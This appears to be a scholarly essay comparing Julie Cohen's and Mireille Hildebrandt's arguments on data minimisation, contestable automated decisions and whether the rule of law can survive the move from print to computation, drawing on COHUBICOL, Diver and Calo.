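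Asia Biega and Michèle Finck's *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* offers some support to both Cohen and Hildebrandt. Biega and Finck show that systems could technically use much less data than they do, which suggests that minimisation is feasible. They also find obstacles to implementing purpose limitation and minimisation meaningfully, as Cohen would expect.

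### Limits on the flow of data

Cohen compares the data rules she wants to environmental rules. A low-flow showerhead reduces water use without asking each bather to agree, and a low-flow rule for data would limit how much a system can harvest and use. A no-flow rule would forbid some transfers altogether, just as border controls keep out farm imports that might carry invasive species. Regulators would have to write these rules so that learning systems could not work around them, and keep checking that the rules worked. Cohen adds that making water more expensive has become easier over the decades, and that data need not stay cheap either.

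One objection is that such rules are paternalistic, because they would take away convenience that many people like. Cohen replies that existing designs already limit people's choices by subjecting them to "the rhythms of organizations" that want their data. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only her rules constrain people, but it does not show that her rules would constrain people less than those designs do. Users would lose something under her rules if, for example, their calendars stopped working with their maps.

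Cohen doubts that mathematics can replace such rules. Differential privacy adds random noise to data so that researchers can study a population without identifying anyone in it. Epidemiologists can use it to study a disease, but a company could also use it to refine psychological targeting. The technique also breaks down where outside apps plug into a platform and where users connect through their devices. Hildebrandt agrees that differential privacy is not enough. In her slides for a 2019 talk, *Privacy as the Protection of the Incomputable Self*, she credits it with reducing the risk of re-identification but lists the manipulation of individuals among the problems it leaves unsolved.

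Cohen would also deliberately make some decisions less precise. Doctors need details about a patient to plan treatment, but she questions whether lenders and benefits agencies need such fine distinctions. In her view, even an accurate prediction treats a person as a collection of data points. A lender might therefore sort applicants into a few broad bands under published rules instead of calculating a separate rate for each. She links this approach to the rule of law, which calls for general rules and treating like cases alike. Safer borrowers in a band would presumably pay more so that riskier ones could pay less, and Cohen accepts that someone still has to explain when this is fair.

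Another of her examples complicates the case for low flow. She praises work by the policy organisation Upturn on other kinds of data that could show lenders that lower-income people are reliable borrowers, even if they have lacked access to conventional credit. These people might benefit if lenders knew more about them. A strict low-flow rule could keep them from getting credit, so regulators would need exceptions, which companies would try to widen.

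### Reasons that people can challenge

Hildebrandt's 2019 article opens with the sentence "Privacy is an affordance", and she argues that privacy should now protect an "incomputable self". She means that a programmer can always model the same person in several ways, and that none of these models defines the person. She is not claiming that people have a hidden core that computers cannot reach. She borrows the philosopher George Herbert Mead's distinction between the "I" who acts and the "me" that I see when I look at myself as others do. The ambiguity of language helps people resist the way others define them. If a system uses a single profile to arrange a person's surroundings, that person has less room to resist, whether or not the profile is correct.

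Hildebrandt's remedy is "agonistic machine learning", a name she takes partly from political theories that treat continuing disagreement as good for democracy. Companies and governments that base decisions on machine learning would have to explore other ways of modelling the same person or event. A designer might have to register the main choices in advance and report results on several measures of success, and the people affected would have a say in what the system is designed to achieve. Her proposal could conflict with Cohen's limits on data flow, because building several models of a person may take more data than building one.

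Hildebrandt also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A judge's breakfast might explain her verdict but cannot justify it. A lender might explain that its software gave weight to an applicant's date of birth and the hour of the purchase, without showing that the refusal was lawful. Hildebrandt thinks lawyers have focused too much on how algorithms work and should demand legal reasons for decisions. But her credit example suggests that these reasons may not help applicants much. A lender that has not unlawfully discriminated can justify refusing a loan by citing its freedom of contract, unless consumer or financial law requires more.

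Hildebrandt identifies a better way for affected people to bring a claim. The GDPR entitles them to information about certain automated decisions, and she points out that they can authorise a non-profit organisation to seek a remedy for them. An organisation that collected many complaints could notice that a lender was offering different loans to different groups, which no single applicant could see.

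### From legal duties to engineering practice

Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires data protection by design, is close to the kind of rule Cohen wants. But Pohle (2019), in *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, reports the legal scholar Ira Rubinstein's criticism that the regulation does not make clear what the duty means or what steps an organisation must take to comply. Pohle thinks engineers deserve similar criticism. If neither lawyers nor engineers can say what the duty requires, a company can present almost any precaution as data protection by design.

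Research that Cohen cites from inside companies is also discouraging. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that privacy had become well integrated into corporate risk management, but preliminary research on the employees who design and maintain products suggests that they view privacy requirements more adversarially. These studies concern management and attitudes, so they do not show whether companies collected less data as a result.

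The way companies write software makes enforcement harder still. Seda Gürses and Joris van Hoboken, whom Cohen also cites, describe products built from separate modules that developers continually rewrite, so a product that a regulator approves in January may be different by March. Cohen concludes that legal limits must operate at the same scale as the companies' design decisions, which would require regulators with new technical skills. She does not address how to win political support for this, though she recognises that harvesting data has become one of the main ways companies make money.

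## Whether the rule of law can survive the change of medium

Cohen's limits on data would need legislatures to write them, regulators to enforce them and courts to hear the disputes. She therefore relies on the rule of law continuing to work in a society that runs largely on software, and Hildebrandt says we cannot take that for granted. Cohen shares the worry, but her main reservation about Hildebrandt's book is about how it connects the rule of law to print.

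### Cohen's objection

Cohen suspects that Hildebrandt's argument may "prove too much", meaning that it also leads to a conclusion we have good reason to reject. If the rule of law depends on features of printed text, and a digital society no longer relies on printed text, such a society apparently cannot have the rule of law, whatever its judges and legislators do. That would also defeat Hildebrandt's proposal of legal protection by design, which is meant to preserve the rule of law in such a society.

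Cohen replies that people could develop another form, which she calls "rule of law prime", as a mathematician writes x′ for a variant of x. A printed statute lets citizens read a rule before they act, because the text stays the same for everyone. Software that changes every week cannot offer that, but its operator could, for example, record which version it applied to each person and let them run their case again with different facts. This might be a poor substitute, but nothing about computers rules it out.

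The sociologist Bruno Latour, whose work on law's "mode of existence" inspired Hildebrandt's, gives Cohen some support. McBride, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of COHUBICOL's study of computational law, reports Latour's view that no radical innovation since Roman times has changed how lawyers declare the law. Latour studied France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, and concluded that its nature did not depend on its files, telephones or database. If legal reasoning has survived several changes of medium, it may also survive the move away from print. But Hildebrandt is concerned with the protection law gives people, which can disappear while lawyers go on reasoning as before. Roman emperors, for example, employed expert jurists without submitting to independent courts.

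Cohen also observes that ideas of the rule of law vary by culture, as administrative law in the United States and Europe shows. An American agency must usually publish a draft rule and consider the public's comments before adopting it, and ordinary federal courts hear most challenges. France and Germany have separate administrative courts. All three countries built these institutions with print, so print evidently allows more than one form of the rule of law. The comparison cannot show that the rule of law would survive without print, because all three countries have relied on it, but it does make it harder to say which features the rule of law would have to keep in a new medium.

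Finally, Cohen argues that the rule of law is only a proxy for justice. Someone who valued it only as a proxy would have little reason to object if a benefits agency used software that gave all claimants exactly what they deserved, without published rules or appeals. But people disagree about what claimants deserve, and somebody would have to check the software's decisions. We use the proxy because we have no agreed way to measure justice directly, and that would still be true in a digital society.

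### How far Hildebrandt's reply meets the objection

In *Law As an Affordance*, Hildebrandt replied that nobody should assume the rule of law will carry over to a world of "preemptive computing", where systems make decisions without people being aware of them. She was concerned about the "testability and contestability" of such decisions. She also rejected technological determinism. Her argument no longer proves too much if it claims only that computation may fail to offer the protection of the rule of law.

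The drawback is that Cohen could accept nearly all of it. Hildebrandt has also made bolder statements. In *Saved by Design?*, published the same year, she wrote that the way law now exists is "on the verge of changing beyond recognition". This forecast needs evidence about how courts and governments are using computers, as well as an account of what print made possible.

Cohen and Hildebrandt are closest on "rule of law prime". In its *Conceptual approach*, Hildebrandt's COHUBICOL project set out to preserve law's essential protections, if necessary by "reconstructing such safeguards in the computational architecture". This is more or less a plan to build what Cohen has in mind. Hildebrandt also provides a standard for judging the result. People must be able to test and contest the decisions that affect them, so the benefits agency without appeals would fail even if its payments were fair.

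Cohen and Hildebrandt differ over how much comfort to take from the possibility that the rule of law can survive the change of medium. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions* describes print as offering "a kind of legal protection by design", even though the inventors of the printing press may never have intended it. Protections that arose by accident once could do so again, but it would be imprudent to count on that, especially when companies deliberately design software for their own purposes.

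The COHUBICOL researchers accept that each jurisdiction sets out its checks and balances differently, but they insist on a common core in which an independent judiciary interprets the law and the powers of the state limit one another. Without that core, there is only "rule by law", in which the government uses law as an instrument of policy. Many American lawyers would agree so far. But the researchers also include effective protection of human rights in the private sphere, which fits European law better than the American doctrine that constitutional rights mainly bind the state. Cohen's point therefore still partly holds, because part of what Hildebrandt wants to save is the product of one legal culture.

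In her wider theory, Hildebrandt follows Radbruch in treating justice as only one of law's aims, so a fairer result does not automatically make up for a less predictable one. Kerr asked in the symposium whether smart technologies could ever "legitimately" displace the rule of law, and hinted that they could not. He noted that only private actors have the authority to change technological defaults. A company whose software produced better outcomes than the courts would still need some right to replace them.

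### Diver and Calo on the missing half of the theory

In *Law as a User*, the legal scholar Laurence Diver (2018) distinguishes law as an affordance of text from the protections that law in turn affords citizens. He finds this distinction missing or only implicit in Hildebrandt's book, but credits her reply with clarifying it. The clarification also helps against Cohen's objection.

Separating these two steps shows that people may lose legal protection in different ways. A government can shut its courts while every statute stays in print. Or the medium may change and law with it, in which case the outcome depends on what the new kind of law offers. McBride writes that a fundamental change in law's environment could cause the "loss or reconfiguration" of contestability and the rule of law. Loss would confirm the conclusion that troubles Cohen, but reconfiguration could lead to the new form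 she hopes for.

Diver and Calo both think that Hildebrandt should have done more with affordances. In his review for the symposium, Calo regretted that she had not organised the book around them, although she already had "the scaffolding for such a thesis". Diver says more specifically that she uses affordances to diagnose the problem and then largely drops them when she turns to legal protection by design: "she opens the door, but does not step through it". This criticism is fair, because Hildebrandt's conditions require engineers to ensure that people can resist and contest a system, but do not specify which features would let them.

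Diver suggests treating law as a user of technology. Lawyers could then ask what a product lets the law do, as designers already ask what it lets customers do. He borrows a scale from the sociologists Jenny Davis and James Chouinard, in which an object can request, demand, allow, encourage, discourage or refuse an action. A steep staircase allows able-bodied people to climb, discourages them from climbing carelessly and refuses wheelchair users. We could use the same scale to describe faults in a benefits website that an engineer could fix. The site might allow appeals but discourage them by hiding the form behind six screens, and it might refuse court review because it keeps no record of how it reached a decision.

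Diver also warns against stretching the concept of affordance. Calo had written that a trespasser might think a house affords him shelter, but that under property law it does not. Diver answers that the house affords a trespasser as much shelter as it affords the owner, and that the law's protection of the house is a separate relationship. He also objects to Calo's statement that courts afford people ways to challenge surveillance, because so much depends on the litigant's money, the court's procedures and even the building. The same objection applies to Hildebrandt whenever she says in general terms that law affords protection, since a court affords little to a tenant who cannot pay a lawyer, whether the law is in print or online.

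Calo later made affordances part of a general method. According to Jotwell, he asks scholars in his book *Law and Technology* to define a technology, examine how it changes human affordances, state their own assumptions and only then choose a legal or policy response.

### What COHUBICOL added

Hildebrandt's project partly addresses these criticisms. Diver joined it as a postdoctoral researcher, and his book *Digisprudence* came out of it. According to *Counting as a Human Being in the Era of Computational Law*, a record in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, Diver proposes design standards that any code-driven or data-driven system should meet. He had earlier criticized Hildebrandt for not doing this.

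According to COHUBICOL's *Goals and objectives*, text-driven law assumes that people can always read a rule in more than one way, which is why they can contest it, while code-driven law assumes that translating a rule into software loses nothing. A tax authority, for example, might waive the penalty for a late return if the taxpayer had a "reasonable excuse". A programmer has to turn this into a list of accepted excuses, such as illness, bereavement and flood. A taxpayer with a good excuse that nobody thought of could have argued her case under the written rule, but the program would reject it.

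Hildebrandt's chapter "Scaling the Past while Freezing the Future" is about data-driven law, which assumes that future cases will resemble past ones and that legal texts fully represent what courts do. If software trained on old judgments predicts that tenants will lose a certain claim, their lawyers may stop bringing it, and then no court can reconsider it.

COHUBICOL concluded that contestation would become illusory if these assumptions replaced the openness of legal rules to interpretation. The researchers call this part of their work speculation, meaning a disciplined attempt to anticipate what the assumptions imply. They did not set out to measure how legal software affects courts. They explain how the protection could fail, which the history of print cannot do, but not how often it has failed.

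Software can also affect a court's work even when the court still makes its own decisions. In a position paper for the project, Hildebrandt pointed out that people may defer too readily to a computer's suggestion, and that when software moves some cases up the queue, others move down without anyone deciding that they should wait.

The project's most practical result is an online Typology of Legal Technologies. For each product, the researchers recorded what its provider claimed it could do, looked for evidence, and considered its possible effect on legal protection. They also applied the method to a Dutch tool for tracking case law and to CoCounsel, a legal assistant built on generative AI. A court could use the same method before buying a system. But failing the assessment does not make a product illegal to sell, so the method still falls short of the enforceable duties Hildebrandt wants.

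### Reasons written by machines

Language models now accept ordinary, ambiguous language and will write out reasons for almost any answer. People's experience of them does not match Cohen's 2017 statement that smart technologies give no reasons for their choices, or Hildebrandt's statement in *Saved by Design?* that computers need "unambiguous instructions, even in the case of machine learning". A benefits agency could attach two pages of generated reasons to every refusal. The claimant would again have a text to interpret and dispute, which seems to restore much of what Hildebrandt valued in print.

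Whether the rule of law can survive the change of medium depends on what purpose legal reasons serve. COHUBICOL's researchers argue that judges cannot apply a rule by logic alone, but must be able to set out the result as a valid argument from the rule and the facts. This requirement restricts what judges and officials can decide. For example, an official who wants to refuse a claim but can find no lawful ground for doing so must grant it.

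Suppose instead that the agency's scoring software refuses a claim and a language model then writes the letter. The model could have written an equally fluent letter granting the claim, so having to give reasons did not constrain the decision. If one model both decides and explains, the claimant still cannot tell from the text whether the reasons affected the decision. Human officials also make up reasons afterwards, but a tribunal can summon them and question them under oath.

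The letter is still useful to the claimant. If it cites savings that she does not have, she can prove the mistake and win, whatever actually led to the refusal. This follows from Hildebrandt's distinction between explaining a decision and justifying it, since the law mainly requires a justification. But the true cause matters for a complaint of discrimination, and a respectable justification can conceal it.

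Software may even offer a protection that courts never had. A tribunal could have the same case run through a model a thousand times with one fact changed, which nobody can ask of a judge. If changing the claimant's nationality changed the outcome while the letter still cited her savings, the tribunal would know that the letter was misleading. The test would reveal only the influences that someone thought to look for, and it would require the exact version of the system that made the decision. Still, it suggests what "testability" could mean in practice, and a rule of law prime might include a right to such testing.

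### Economic power and the medium of law

A tribunal can run such tests only if the company that owns the system has to hand it over. Cohen deals with this kind of power in *Between Truth and Power* (2019), which Hildebrandt reviewed for Jotwell in 2020. Cohen argues that powerful companies have used legal rights, duties, immunities and powers to move from a market economy to one organised around platforms. For example, she traces how legislatures and courts allowed companies to build up large patent portfolios as bargaining chips, whereas lawyers usually argue over whether patents should reward inventors or investors.

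Cohen draws on the economist Karl Polanyi, who argued in 1944 that law and politics make markets. In the nineteenth century, industrial capitalism turned land, labour and money into commodities, and the resulting harm provoked "countermovements" that won market reforms and a stronger state. Cohen thinks platform capitalism requires new countermovements, but in the book's chapter on fundamental rights she doubts that campaigners have yet built institutions able to protect everyone.

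This history gives another reason to doubt that the medium is the main threat to the rule of law. In Cohen's account, companies weakened legal institutions largely through legislation, litigation and contracts, which all work on paper. Hildebrandt called the book "painful reading" for a lawyer committed to the rule of law, and agreed that the powers that check one another in a constitution need reinventing. But, referring to the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, she added that reforming institutions is not enough and that lawyers must also help redesign the technology. Her example was the GDPR's duty of data protection by design, which authorities can enforce and which changes how systems work.

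The difference in emphasis would matter to a government choosing what to do first. Cohen's analysis suggests that breaking up a dominant platform into five companies would help, because each would have less power over legislators and users. But if all five kept profiling people in secret, Hildebrandt's problem would remain, since users still could not contest profiling they could not see. If the government instead left the platform intact and required it to make its decisions contestable, the company would have a reason to weaken the requirement and the money to lobby against it. Cohen's later work thus makes her hope for a rule of law prime look harder to fulfil than it did in 2017, because the companies best placed to build one would often lose power by doing so.
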